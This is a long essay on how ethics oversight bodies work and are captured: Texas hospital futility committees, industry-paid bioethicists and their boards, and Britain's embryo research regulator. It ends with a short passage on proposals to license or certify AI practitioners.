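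| Patient moved to another hospital within ten days | 11 |
| Hospital extended treatment, or patient moved later | 5 |

That is one letter per hospital per year, which fits the estimate by the Cook Children's chair that doctors there used the procedure "maybe once a year". Hospitals withdrew treatment in about 3% of the futility disputes. Transfers were uncommon, but some families did find one during the search period.

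Later counts are harder to interpret. Lance Lunsford (2014), a spokesman for the Texas Hospital Association, reported from its surveys that hospitals had started the procedure twice in 2009, once in 2010 and 21 times in 2011. A jump that large probably reflects differences in which hospitals answered the survey more than changes in how often hospitals used the procedure.

None of these numbers measures how often the committees were right. Doctors decide which cases to bring, and if they bring only the clearest ones, even a strict, independent committee would usually agree with them.

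### The case for the Act

Defenders can point out that most disputes ended without a forced withdrawal. In its *Emergency Motion to Expedite* (2020), Cook Children's Medical Center told the Texas Supreme Court that the Act had been "a vital tool for spurring difficult conversations" for over 20 years. Some families surely agreed to stop treatment because they could see how the process would end, but for others the formal meeting may have been the first time anyone explained the prognosis properly.

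Life support can also hurt the patient, and a sedated baby cannot ask anyone to stop. Cook Children's said in a public statement that it believed Tinslee reacted in pain when she was not sedated and paralyzed, and that it had approached nearly 20 other hospitals at her family's request. If those hospitals all refuse, a rule that the family always decides would require the same nurses to continue treatment they consider cruel, possibly for years.

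Courts are the usual alternative, but they are slow. The litigation over a temporary order for Tinslee took 14 months. In Pope's figures, a third of the patients whose families received a letter died within ten days, and few of them would have lived long enough for a court to rule. The need for speed is real, but it is hard to see why it required giving families only 48 hours' notice when patients had often been in the hospital for weeks.

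### What the 2023 amendment changed

Legislators had filed bills to change the Act since 2007. The bill that passed took hundreds of hours of negotiation, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023). The Texas Catholic Conference of Bishops' *SUPPORT HB 3162* lists Texas Right to Life, a disability coalition and the state's hospital and medical associations as supporters.

The amendment addressed many of the appeals court's complaints. Under the Texas Health and Safety Code's *Procedure if Not Effectuating Directive or Treatment Decision for Certain Patients* (2023), a family can bring a lawyer and an outside doctor to the meeting and respond to the hospital's account. The committee must consider listed factors, such as whether the treatment causes pain that outweighs its benefit and whether it goes against the patient's documented wishes, but must not judge the patient's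 quality of life. The procedure no longer applies to patients who can make and communicate their own decisions.

One new rule addresses a situation like Tinslee's. A hospital must generally perform a tracheostomy or insert a feeding tube if another hospital says the procedure would make it more likely to accept the patient, the current hospital's doctors judge it medically appropriate, and the family consents. The 25-day period starts only after the procedure.

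The longer deadlines help families less than they appear to. According to Lunsford's figures, hospitals gave an average of 7.9 days' notice in 2011, so the seven-day minimum mostly helps families at hospitals that gave less notice than usual. Even 25 days would not have been enough for Tinslee. Texas Right to Life reported that a doctor had agreed to perform her tracheostomy in July 2020, eight months after the original deadline.

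Under the amendment, the hospital still chooses the committee. Members still need no credential, and the law doesn't specify how strong the doctor's evidence must be. The treating doctors and the family must leave before the committee deliberates, but members who work for the hospital may stay. A judge can still only extend the time allowed to find another hospital.

The legislature could have changed who sits on the committee without weakening its power, for example by requiring that most members come from other hospitals. Making a committee's decisions binding does not make its members independent. It can make their dependence more harmful, because a hospital that appoints its own committee is also legally protected when that committee approves. A law that shielded an AI company from lawsuits whenever its own safety board approved a release would have the same flaw, because the company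 would have a strong incentive to appoint people who say yes.

An amendment that took effect on September 1, 2023, made it easier to find out how Texas committees use their power. Hospitals must now report each case to the state within 180 days of notifying the family, and the state publishes yearly totals. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) states that the agency received no reports from that date through the end of 2023. Because hospitals had 180 days to file, they could have held several committee meetings in those four months without yet having to report any of them.

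## Bioethicists paid by drug and biotechnology companies

Texas law protects doctors and hospitals from lawsuits when a hospital's ethics committee sides with the doctor. Biotechnology companies get no such protection from an ethics board, and no law requires them to have one, but several set up boards in the 1990s and others hired individual bioethicists as consultants. Daniel Callahan, who had cofounded the Hastings Center, called this "a semi-scandalous situation for my field", as Carl Elliott reported in the London Review of Books. Elliott, a philosopher with a medical degree at the University of Minnesota, made the fullest case that industry was capturing bioethics, though his argument fits some of the companies better than others.

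### When Geron asked for advice

Geron, a California biotechnology company, paid for the research that first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue in the body. Scientists destroy human embryos to obtain these cells, so the company expected opposition.

Geron asked for ethical advice rather late. Its patent counsel dates the company's work on stem cells to 1995, when the federal government would not fund it and Geron decided to pay for research at three universities (*Stem Cells Ethics Patents and Politics Biotech Roundtable*, Pharmaceutical Executive). *Geron Corporation and the Role of Ethics Advice* (Eaton, Farquharson and Ozawa, 2004) reports that Thomas Okarma, the head of research, set up an ethics advisory board in 1998. The board convened that September, according to Counterbalance's *Private Sector Oversight*, part of a report for the American Association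 for the Advancement of Science. The scientists had published their results by mid-November, so they had presumably finished most of the work before the board could advise on it.

People who were there disagree about how the board began. Brian interviewed executives and board members at several companies for *Assessing Corporate Bioethics* (2012). Michael West, who was at Geron until 1998, told her he started organizing the board after meeting theologians in Berkeley in 1994. In other accounts, Okarma approached scholars at Stanford and Berkeley in 1997. Even in West's account, Geron paid for three years of research before the board convened.

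The board could still influence what Geron did next. *Research with Human Embryonic Stem Cells* (Lebacqz, Mendiola and colleagues, 1999), a statement by the board's members, appeared in the Hastings Center's journal in March 1999 along with dissenting views. All five agreed that scientists could do this research ethically under certain conditions. Geron had also just bought the ability to clone animals and tissues, and this time it had a board in place before the hardest questions arose. But the company did not have to follow the board's advice. The association's report concluded that such boards have the most influence if they review research as it starts. An AI lab that consults ethicists only after training a model puts them in much the same position as Geron's board.

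Geron did get good publicity. West recalled that the company was able to put the board's proposed guidelines online the day the scientific papers came out, and that its chief executive phoned to thank him for this, saying, "We shined that day."

### The board at Advanced Cell Technology

By then, West had moved to Advanced Cell Technology (ACT), a small company in Worcester, Massachusetts. In November 1998 ACT announced that it had made hybrid cells from human and cow material, and President Clinton asked his bioethics commission to investigate. West set up an ethics board soon afterward, though he told Brian that the uproar was not the reason.

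He recruited Ronald Green, a professor of religion at Dartmouth College, as its chair. Green recalls in *Under advisement* that West showed him a presentation on how understanding egg and sperm cells might lead to cures for diseases of aging. Green volunteered, and he writes that there were "no material rewards for this work". Brian's interviews support his account of the pay. Members could claim $200 a day, the government's rate for its own advisers, and several took nothing. One member told Brian, "If you can be bought for that, you're pretty cheap!" ACT was often short of cash and sometimes slow to repay even members' travel costs.

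ACT chose board members who already accepted research on human embryos in principle, which was the main question, so it did not need to buy their agreement. One member admitted to Brian that he had arrived with a bias in favor of the company's mission. Another compared the board to the committees that oversee animal experiments, where someone who opposed all such experiments could contribute nothing useful. West was franker in a book that Brian quotes, saying of assembling an ethics panel that "it all depends on who you pick".

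Within those limits, the board did substantive work, which Green describes in Scientific American's *The Ethical Considerations*. Before ACT tried to clone a human embryo for its stem cells, the members discussed whether it was right to create one in order to destroy it. Most of them preferred to call it an "activated egg", and they decided that the possible treatments justified the research. They set the payment for egg donors at $4,000, roughly what fertility patients in New England were paying, so that the money would not lead women to overlook the risks. They also advised against taking cells from children, except from an infant who was dying of a genetic disease.

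The board also opposed the company's lawyers, who wanted egg donors to sign away any claim to profits from the research. Federal rules forbid such waivers in consent forms, but the lawyers argued that the rules did not apply because ACT was spending its own money. The members fought for the federal standard anyway. In *Overseeing Research on Therapeutic Cloning* (2002), they answered critics who had called the board window dressing. They wrote that ACT's scientists and managers had listened to them, and cited a scientist who had changed a project after asking their advice.

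So the members probably made ACT's research safer and fairer for the women who took part. But these changes concerned how ACT did the research, and the board is not known to have stopped the company from doing anything it wanted to do.

West told Brian that he had wanted to give the board a veto, but that his lawyers had advised him this would breach his duty to shareholders. He gave the Associated Press a similar explanation in 2001, saying that his shareholders would think him irresponsible (Elias, 2001, *Absent federal oversight, stem cell companies police themselves*). The legal argument may be weaker than it sounds, since companies often accept limits on their own decisions, such as a lender's conditions. But investors had little reason to want this restriction, and no law required them to accept it.

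The members got what West called the "power of the pen" instead of a veto. He said they could see everything the company did and could denounce it in the newspapers as long as they kept technical secrets. Green told Elias that his power came from being able to protest publicly if ACT broke the board's guidelines. But he refused to give Elias more than a summary of the guidelines, so the public would have had to take Green's word for what counted as a breach.

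One member, the bioethicist Glenn McGee, resigned in October 2000 and went public the following July by posting his resignation letter online. He complained that ACT had not told him it was cloning animals, including an endangered wild ox, and that it used the board to justify controversial research. He repeated his criticisms to a Senate committee. West apologized to McGee at a hearing and admitted that he should have told every member about the ox, although Green had known. The other members were furious with McGee, who had never attended a meeting. ACT was embarrassed but went on with its plans to clone human embryos.

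A lack of investment eventually halted the company's cloning program, which its ethics board could not do. President Bush opposed this kind of cloning and supported bills to ban it, and Green recalls that venture capital then became scarce. ACT ran out of money for the program in late 2002 and suspended it until investors returned.

### Eli Lilly's gift to the Hastings Center

The Hastings Center began by refusing corporate money, but by 2000 it was accepting $25,000 a year from Eli Lilly, the maker of the antidepressant Prozac, as its largest annual corporate donation. That year the center's journal published a special issue on Prozac. In the most critical article, the psychiatrist David Healy argued that drug companies were selling mental illnesses to sell drugs. Lilly ended its annual donation, citing the special issue.

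*Pharma Buys a Conscience* (Elliott, 2001) is the main source for this story. Elliott helped put the issue together and wrote for it, so he was hardly neutral, but Lilly had stated its motive in a letter.

Some bioethicists were encouraged that the editors had published the articles without worrying about Lilly's reaction. Others thought editors should never face such a choice, because if enough of them do, some will choose the money. Both groups have a point. The center kept its independence and lost $25,000, which it could afford. But an editor at a center that relied on one company for half its budget might never commission such an article, leaving no rejected manuscript for outsiders to find.

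Healy's next experience shows how hard this kind of influence is to trace. In November 2000 he lectured at a Toronto psychiatric center that had already hired him to run its mood disorders program. He mentioned his worry that Prozac might lead some patients to suicide. Shortly afterward, the center withdrew the job. Lilly had given the center $1.5 million, and companies provided 52% of the program's funding. Officials insisted that Lilly had nothing to do with their decision, and Elliott concedes that nobody can know. The officials may have acted on their own to avoid offending a donor, or may have disliked the lecture.

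### A task force on consulting

After newspapers began writing about bioethicists on company payrolls, ASBH and the American Society of Law, Medicine and Ethics asked ten bioethicists to propose standards for such work. *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector* (Brody, Dubbler and colleagues, 2002), the resulting report, endorsed paid consulting for industry and allowed consultants to advertise. The two societies did not endorse its conclusions.

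Eight of the report's ten authors had done this kind of consulting. They admitted this but would not name the companies or the sums, saying they "felt no need" to. The policy of the journal that published the report required such disclosure. According to Elliott, the presidents of the two sponsoring societies were also working for biotechnology companies when they set up the task force.

The task force perhaps needed two or three members with consulting experience, since rules written without them might have made little sense in practice, but it did not need eight. The refusal to name clients is harder to excuse. Laurie Zoloth was one of the ten authors, and her place on Geron's board was public knowledge. In *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves*, an article about the business of bioethics, she called it "extremely important to disclose who you consult for". *Who will watch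 the watchers?* (2002), a commentary in the same issue of the journal, described the report's publication as a troubling moment for the field.

### Carl Elliott's argument

Elliott observes that the bioethicists whom companies hire tend to be directors of major centers, journal editors, writers of standard textbooks and presidents of professional societies. A company that only wanted advice on a consent form could get it from someone less famous. Elliott infers that companies are also paying for these bioethicists' influence over the field and the public.

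A company can also choose a bioethicist who already agrees with it. Bioethicists disagree about many questions, so an executive can read their published work and call one whose view is convenient. Rasmussen (2006), in *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations*, calls this "cherry picking" and points out that the adviser may never know about it. The adviser gives an honest opinion and has done nothing wrong.

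Nobody can easily check whether payment has influenced an ethicist's judgment. Thomas Donaldson, who taught business ethics at the Wharton School, had compared ethics consultants to outside accountants, who also take money from their clients but stay honest because they need a good reputation. Elliott replies that a second accountant can discover that the first one ignored false figures. If an ethicist changes her mind about placebo trials after a drug company hires her, outsiders have no similar way to tell whether she heard a good argument or wanted the fee.

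The usual remedy is to disclose the payments. Elliott thinks this would mostly make them look normal, because readers who see the same line about consulting fees under every article will stop noticing it. A consultant who enjoys the work and wants to be asked again also learns how much criticism the client will tolerate. In Elliott's view, she may offer "the occasional whisper" of prudent advice but has a reason to avoid anything more serious. He concludes that ethics consultants "look like watchdogs but can be used like show dogs", since the company can tell its critics that it has consulted an ethicist.

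Elliott adds that the payment would be wrong even if it didn't change the bioethicist's advice. A policeman who takes money to overlook a speeding driver has accepted a bribe even if he then writes the ticket. This part of the argument is weaker, because a driver who pays a policeman wants him to neglect his duty, while a company may sincerely want advice. Elliott's comparison with judges is better. Judges are paid too, but nobody would trust them if one side's lawyers paid their salaries.

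The selection problem Rasmussen describes is the most troubling part of the case because it can occur without any corruption. ACT's board shows that strict limits on fees would not solve it. A certificate would not either, because the bioethicists companies wanted were already among the most respected in the field, and their standing made them useful. Rasmussen doubts that forcing companies to hire their opponents would achieve much beyond constant disagreement. But someone other than the company could choose the advisers, as the health secretary and Congress did for government commissions. That would at least stop executives from choosing advisers for the answers they expect them to give.

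### The case for advising companies

Zoloth answered complaints about company money by saying, "All money comes from somewhere." Hospitals pay their ethicists and universities pay their professors, and nobody concludes that their opinions are worthless. Bioethicists had urged drug companies for years to take ethics seriously, and it seemed odd to refuse when companies finally asked for help. She thought access to powerful people and secret knowledge was a stronger temptation than fees, and that working for nothing did not remove it. She advised bioethicists to work in groups, name their clients and remember that they are responsible to society as well as to the company.

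Elliott agrees about hospitals but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks hospital bioethicists are often captured too, because the doctors they are supposed to restrain are richer and more respected.

The task force argued that companies face ethical problems but lack the "internal resources" to deal with them. Elliott answered that the same could be said of the Mafia, but that does little to answer the argument. The biologists running a small company may not know how to ask a woman for her eggs, and someone has to tell them. A critic who refuses to work with the company will also have a hard time learning what it is planning.

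Consultants also say they have stopped unethical projects but cannot give details because they signed confidentiality agreements. This may well be true, but a consultant who had stopped nothing could make the same claim, so it cannot settle the argument.

George Poste, the research chief at the large drug company SmithKline Beecham, brought together a board of prominent scholars to discuss subjects such as genetic testing and genetically modified crops. Brian thinks it was probably the first private bioethics board. The company never announced it, even when members suggested doing so, and since hardly anyone outside knew it existed, it could do little for the company's image. Poste apparently wanted the discussion itself, but he did not ask the members for recommendations or measure the board's effect, and they had no say over the company's research. He left when the company merged with Glaxo,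 and the board then closed.

The editors of the American Journal of Bioethics dismissed Elliott's criticism in a 2005 blog post, Bioethics Today's *Pharma Owns Bioethics [and Other Fables]*, writing that there was "no evidence whatsoever" that industry was turning bioethics into its tool. They added that drug money supported virtually every institution where bioethicists worked. They meant this as a defense, but it also suggests that a bioethicist with no connection to the industry would be hard to find.

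### Interviews at thirteen companies

Mackie, Taylor and colleagues (2006), in *Lessons on Ethical Decision Making from the Bioscience Industry*, studied what companies did about ethics. They invited 19 companies known for interesting approaches, and 13 agreed to take part. Over two years, the researchers conducted more than 100 interviews with managers and executives and wrote a case study of each company.

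The companies considered ethics in hiring and performance reviews, trained their staff, held public meetings and hired outside advisers. At Merck, employees could call an anonymous helpline. Novo Nordisk, a Danish insulin maker, had internal auditors who went from department to department checking whether people followed the company's ethical commitments. Two mid-sized companies relied mainly on outside ethics boards.

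In one case, an adviser seems to have challenged a company's whole way of selling its product. The start-up Sciona was selling health and diet advice based on people's genes directly to consumers. Its ethics consultant encouraged it to reconsider this and to talk to Britain's Human Genetics Commission. The study does not report how much money was at stake or what Sciona would have done otherwise.

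The researchers had also planned to compare how well the different methods worked, but gave up because too few of the companies had tried to find out. The study is therefore a useful catalog of what some willing companies said they did, and each company approved its own case study before publication. The researchers checked the descriptions against documents and interviewed more than one person at each company, so the companies probably didn't invent practices such as helplines. But an ethics program can exist exactly as described without ever stopping a bad decision. Novas (2006), in *What Is the Bioscience Industry Doing to Address the Ethical Issues*, suggested that researchers observe board meetings.

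Boyd and Rogers (2006), in *Industry and Bioethics*, objected to the researchers' own ties to industry. Members of the team had received industry money and had links with companies in the study, and some of those companies later funded them. The researchers disclosed all this but did not discuss how it might have affected their work.

In *Authors' Reply*, Mackie, Taylor and colleagues (2006) answered that most of the study's money came from public sources and that nobody worked on the case study of a company they had ties to. They wrote that disclosure was the normal standard in medical research, and that critics who doubted the findings should "roll up their sleeves" and repeat the study. The challenge was fair, but few took it up. A later paper, *Ethical decision-making in biopharmaceutical research and development*, still cited only the 13-company project on how the industry makes ethical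 decisions, although Brian had by then interviewed people at several companies for her dissertation.

### Whether payment changes a bioethicist's conclusions

There is good evidence that companies paid bioethicists, that at least one company chose advisers who shared its basic view, and that Lilly stopped giving money after criticism. Elliott and his allies infer from this that bioethicists change their judgments to suit the companies. They may be right, but nobody appears to have measured the effect. Boyd and Rogers, who sided with Elliott, acknowledged in 2006 that without a comprehensive study they could not confidently claim that industry-funded bioethics was biased. *Funding and Forums for ELSI Research* (Morrissey and Walker 2012) later compared the funding of research on the ethics of genomics with its topics and methods, but not with its conclusions.

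Elliott's own evidence is that he had never read an ethics article that criticized the industry funding it. The Hastings Center was taking Lilly's money when it published Healy, so the Prozac issue is close to a counterexample, and it also helps explain why there are so few others.

There is better data on the effects of financial ties in medical research. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis of reviews on sugary drinks, in which authors with financial ties to industry were five times more likely than others to report no link between the drinks and weight gain. In another analysis, authors who favored the diabetes drug rosiglitazone were 4.3 times more likely to have financial conflicts than authors who opposed it. Boyd and Rogers thought it naive to suppose that bioethicists are immune to whatever causes this, and they were probably right.

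Even these figures do not show that money changed anyone's mind, because a company may fund researchers who already agree with it. Researchers could test this by comparing what bioethicists wrote about, say, embryo research before and after a company hired them, but they would need a reliable record of who worked for whom and when. The company gets a favorable opinion either way, so the difference may not matter much to the public, but it does matter for choosing a remedy. Lower fees might help if money changes minds, but they would not stop companies from choosing bioethicists who already agree with them.

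### Glenn McGee, Celltex and the rules on disclosure

McGee, who had criticized corporate ethics boards to the Senate in 2001, was also the founding editor of the American Journal of Bioethics, the field's most cited journal. In December 2011 he became president for ethics and strategic initiatives at Celltex, a Houston company involved in selling unproven stem cell treatments. *Editor's Move Sparks Backlash* (Cyranoski, 2012) reported that he was still editing the journal two months later. According to *Bioethics Backlash* (Richards), McGee said he hoped to bring ethical standards to the company's trials and would leave the journal on March 1.

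John Lantos, a former president of ASBH, quit the journal's editorial board in protest. According to the Center for Health Journalism's *Second Editor Leaves Ethics Journal in Less Than a Year*, he asked people to imagine the editor of the New England Journal of Medicine becoming a vice president at Merck and staying on as editor. Another board member, Lawrence McCullough, defended McGee and said the critics did "not have the facts right", BioEdge reported. McGee left Celltex before the end of February. One of the journal's two new editors was his wife, Summer Johnson McGee. The other, David Magnus, said he had recommended her.

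Elliott had written to the FDA about Celltex. The company responded by threatening his university, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Slap* (2012). Celltex could not fire Elliott because he did not work there, but it could still try to pressure his employer.

Bioethics was slow to adopt disclosure rules. In the early 2000s the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, found a published conflict-of-interest policy at only one of 89 bioethics organizations and published disclosure requirements at only two of 53 journals. *Conflicts of interest policies for authors, peer reviewers, and editors* (Master, Werner and colleagues, 2018) examined 63 bioethics journals and also asked editors about unpublished rules. By then 57% had a policy for authors, but only 25% had one for peer reviewers and 19% for editors. Biomedical journals did much better in comparable studies.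 Very few of the bioethics journals specified consequences for breaking the rules.

ASBH's 2014 code requires consultants to manage their conflicts of interest, but it covers advice on patient care in hospitals and similar institutions, not advice to a company about its research. For company work, a bioethicist answers mostly to the journals that publish her and to her university. Journals that require disclosure usually ask authors to name the company. Elliott complained in 2001 that readers could not tell an author who had received a hundred dollars from one who had received hundreds of thousands.

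A stricter disclosure rule would have made little difference in McGee's case, because Celltex had announced his appointment in a press release. His critics already knew whom he worked for, and they wanted him to give up one of the two jobs.

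## Britain's embryo research regulator

British fertility clinics also pay for their own oversight, but they cannot choose their regulator. Since 1991 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has licensed the clinics that create human embryos outside the body and the laboratories that experiment on them. Doing this work without a license is a crime. Members of the HFEA need no qualification in ethics, and British bioethicists had not organized as a profession when Parliament gave the authority these powers.

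### The Warnock Committee

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), was born in England in 1978. Doctors who fertilized eggs in a dish often had embryos left over, and Britain had no law on whether scientists could experiment on them. In 1982 the government asked Mary Warnock, a philosopher and former headmistress, to lead an inquiry. Her committee of 16 included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and a developmental biologist.

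The members of the Warnock committee never agreed on the moral status of an embryo. Three opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research. Warnock doubted that arguing would settle the question. She looked for rules that people with different views could accept, and she thought most people wanted some limit, even if they disagreed about where it should be.

In its 1984 report, the committee's majority put the limit at 14 days after fertilization. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will form, appears at about day 15. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is arguably not yet one individual. There was no biological reason to choose exactly 14 days, and Warnock wanted a number that was easy to enforce. "Everyone can count up to 14," she said, as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human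 embryo research* (2026).

The limit also didn't stop scientists from doing anything they could do at the time. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) points out that when Parliament wrote the limit into law, nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for 14 days. Lawmakers who want to limit AI models might likewise find it easier to agree on a limit before any company can reach it.

Even so, Parliament came close to banning embryo research completely. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to give initial approval to Enoch Powell's bill to outlaw it, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. Two leading medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing scheme, and scientists campaigned for the research, arguing that it might prevent infertility and inherited disease. In 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research under license.

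### How licensing works

Under the 1990 Act, creating, keeping or using a human embryo outside the body without a license can bring up to two years in prison. Keeping one past 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes sooner, can bring up to ten years, and the authority cannot license it. The rules apply whoever funds the work, so a company paying for its own research needs a license in Britain, while in the United States it can often avoid a review board. If a similar law covered AI models, a company could not legally launch one until the regulator approved it.

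A scientist who wants a research license must show that the project serves a purpose listed in the law, such as understanding miscarriage or serious disease, and that it needs human embryos. She must also name someone to be legally responsible for the work. The license covers one project for up to three years. Inspectors visit clinics at least every two years and can examine their records. The HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) divide licensing decisions between a committee and an executive panel, and applicants can appeal against a refusal.

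The health secretary appoints all the authority's members. The chair and deputy chair cannot be doctors, embryo researchers or people who fund such research. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* requires at least a third but fewer than half of the other members to come from these groups. The authority therefore always has members who understand the science, but they cannot outvote the rest. On a US research review board or a Texas hospital committee, by contrast, the institution's employees can outvote everyone else.

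Ruth Deech, a lawyer who chaired the authority from 1994 to 2002, said in a House of Lords debate in June 2026 that her job had been to explain the science and its ethical problems in language everyone could understand (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Her fellow members on the authority had included a bishop, a rabbi and an actress.

### Mitochondrial donation

The authority's handling of mitochondrial donation shows how the system deals with a technique its founders did not foresee. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause fatal diseases of the brain, heart and muscles. In the version British doctors have used, they fertilize the mother's egg and a donor's egg, remove the nuclear DNA from the donor's egg, and replace it with the parents' nuclear DNA from the mother's egg. The child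 inherits nearly all of its genes from its parents and a few from the donor. A girl could pass the donor's mitochondria to her children, so the procedure can affect later generations too.

British law barred doctors from starting a pregnancy with such an embryo. But when Parliament amended the Act in 2008, it allowed ministers to make an exception for mitochondrial disease if both houses approved. From 2011 the authority repeatedly asked a panel of scientists to review the evidence on safety. In 2012 the Nuffield Council, an independent body that advises on bioethics, concluded that the treatment would be ethical if it proved safe and effective. The authority also consulted the public that year, through workshops, open meetings, a survey of about a thousand people and an online questionnaire. It reported broad support, although the people who chose to fill in the questionnaire were more hostile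 than those in the survey.

In February 2015 the Commons approved the exception by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords by 280 to 48. Members of Parliament voted according to conscience rather than party. Under the new rules, a clinic still needs a license for the technique, and the authority must then approve each patient after confirming that her children would face a serious risk of disease. The authority licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and approved the first patients the following year.

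In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that seven women had given birth to eight babies. All eight were healthy at birth. Their levels of faulty mitochondria ranged from undetectable to 16%, well below the levels that usually cause disease. These early results are good, but eight young children cannot show whether the technique is safe over a lifetime.

This process was slow, and some women probably grew too old for treatment while they waited. Without it, though, they might not have had faster and safer treatment at home. By 2016 the US Congress had barred regulators from considering applications for this kind of treatment. That year a New York doctor announced a birth from a related technique that he had carried out in Mexico, where no regulator had to approve it. In Britain the scientists who wanted to use the technique, the officials who checked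 it and the politicians who allowed it were different people, and each group could have stopped it.

### Why British doctors accepted outsiders

Until the 1980s, British doctors and scientists largely set their own ethical rules, with little objection from politicians. *The Making of British Bioethics* (2014), by the historian Duncan Wilson, attributes the change partly to new technology and scandals, but more to politics. Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in 1979, distrusted professions that policed themselves and wanted them to answer to outsiders, a role well suited to a philosopher who was neither a doctor nor a scientist.

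Wilson also shows that the outsiders made themselves useful to doctors. In his 1980 BBC lectures, the lawyer Ian Kennedy argued that many supposedly medical decisions were really moral ones, and that the public should help set the standards for them. Kennedy and Warnock both argued that outside oversight would help medicine by preserving public trust and relieving doctors of sole responsibility for difficult choices, and many doctors and scientists came to agree.

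Thatcher's distrust of professions explains the timing better than technology does, since American doctors also offered IVF and got no comparable regulator. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because doctors remained a majority of the members of the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, until 2009. Embryo researchers probably accepted much stricter control because they had seen from Powell's bill that they might otherwise face a ban. AI companies might also be more willing to accept a regulator if they thought the alternative was a halt to their work.

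### Complaints about the authority

Opponents of embryo research think the authority is too permissive. Right To Life UK objects in *HFEA propose removal of 14 day limit for experimenting on human embryos* that the regulator has sought wider powers for itself and more embryo research. Someone who believes an embryo has the same rights as a child will find any licensing system too permissive, and will probably not want to help run one. The authority's members are therefore likely to accept embryo research in principle, as the ethics board at Advanced Cell Technology did. Defenders can reply that Parliament, not the authority, chose to allow the research, after years of public argument in which opponents nearly won.

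The authority's funding also raises the worry that clinics could capture it. Most of its income comes from clinics, largely through a fee for each treatment, so it earns more when they treat more patients. Patients themselves pay for 73% of treatment, and many clinics belong to large commercial groups, according to HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for the June debate. But clinics must pay the fees, and a clinic that dislikes a decision cannot switch to another regulator, as a drug company can with a commercial review board. Clinics also have no say over who sits on the authority.

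Some evidence suggests that the authority can push clinics in a direction they might not choose. Clinics used to transfer several embryos at once to improve the odds of pregnancy, which often led to twins or triplets and put mothers and babies at risk. Geeta Nargund, a doctor and board member, told the Lords that multiple births had fallen from 30% of IVF births in the 1990s to 3%. Better techniques surely helped as well.

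Robert Winston, a pioneer of IVF, said in the same debate that the authority was "no longer fit for purpose". He said inspectors had praised his laboratory one year and condemned it the next, although nothing they had praised had changed. He blamed jealousy among inspectors who worked in private practice, and said the second review had driven one of Europe's best embryologists out of embryo research. This is one man's account of an old grievance, but inspectors from inside a field can be rivals as well as friends of the people they inspect. Winston also said that experts abroad laughed at the authority, while Deech said they admired and copied it, but both had an obvious stake in the question.

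The authority's main complaint is that its powers are too blunt. It can suspend or remove a license but cannot fine a clinic. Closing a clinic could interrupt treatment for women who have little time left to conceive, so a clinic that breaks lesser rules can be fairly confident it will stay open. An AI regulator would face the same problem if its only power were to shut down a model that millions of people relied on.

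The law has also fallen behind the industry. Parliament last amended the Act in 2008. Apricity, an online company that arranged IVF at licensed clinics, told its patients just before Christmas 2024 that it was about to close. One couple was waiting for an embryo transfer, but the authority could not step in because it regulates only physical clinics. Scientists can now grow embryo models from stem cells, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics says these models fall outside the current rules.

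Laws that are slow to change have advantages too. If the authority could rewrite its own limits, the scientists and companies it regulates would have a reason to lobby it constantly. Parliament reached a reasonable compromise with the mitochondrial exception by deciding in advance what ministers could propose and keeping the final vote for itself.

### The proposal to extend the 14-day limit

In 2016 scientists learned to keep embryos alive for almost two weeks, and they now destroy some at the 14-day limit only because the law requires it. They want to study the following weeks, when many of the problems that cause miscarriages and birth defects begin. In late 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit to 28 days, as reported in BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, acknowledged that some people who accept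 the current rule think scientists should learn more from the first 14 days before going further.

On December 8, 2026, the Nuffield Council went slightly further, recommending a limit of 30 days. That would let scientists watch the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, finish closing. For each project that went beyond 14 days, researchers would have to justify a time limit, which the authority would enforce as a condition of the license. The council had consulted the public at length, including at a citizens' summit of about 110 people.

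Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, criticized the proposal in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She argued that the public supported an extension because it had heard about future benefits from scientists, who have the most to gain. She also doubted that the 14-day rule had ever been a moral constraint, since it forbade something nobody could do and scientists asked to change it once they could. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, replied in effect that the public wants research on miscarriage and stillbirth, which scientists cannot do without studying the stages when these problems arise.

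Smajdor is right that a limit is not worth much if it moves whenever researchers reach it, but this one has held for the ten years since they came close, even though the regulator now wants to relax it. The bishop of Chelmsford, who had her children after IVF treatment under Winston, told the Lords in June that the limit should stay. Judith Blake, speaking for the government, said there was no time to reform the Act in the current session of Parliament. Neither the authority nor the Nuffield Council can change the limit, so a British scientist who keeps an embryo alive past day 14 still risks ten years in prison.

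## Codes, certificates and licences proposed for AI practitioners

Britain licenses fertility clinics and embryo research projects, while several scholars want governments to license the people who build AI, much as states license doctors. Others would start with a code of ethics or a certificate. All of them hope AI developers can become a profession roughly as doctors did.

### Mittelstadt's four differences from medicine

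By 2019 at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled the short list that bioethicists use. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that the resemblance was misleading because AI development lacks four things that medicine has.

Medicine has a common aim that AI development lacks. Doctors disagree about what health is, but law and professional codes require them to put the patient first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. When a résumé-screening program rejects an applicant, the applicant is not the developer's client, and the developer's employer answers to shareholders.

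Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association has expanded its code over more than 150 years, often after scandals, and the code now includes detailed guidance on particular treatments. The codes of the two largest computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, are short and abstract by comparison.

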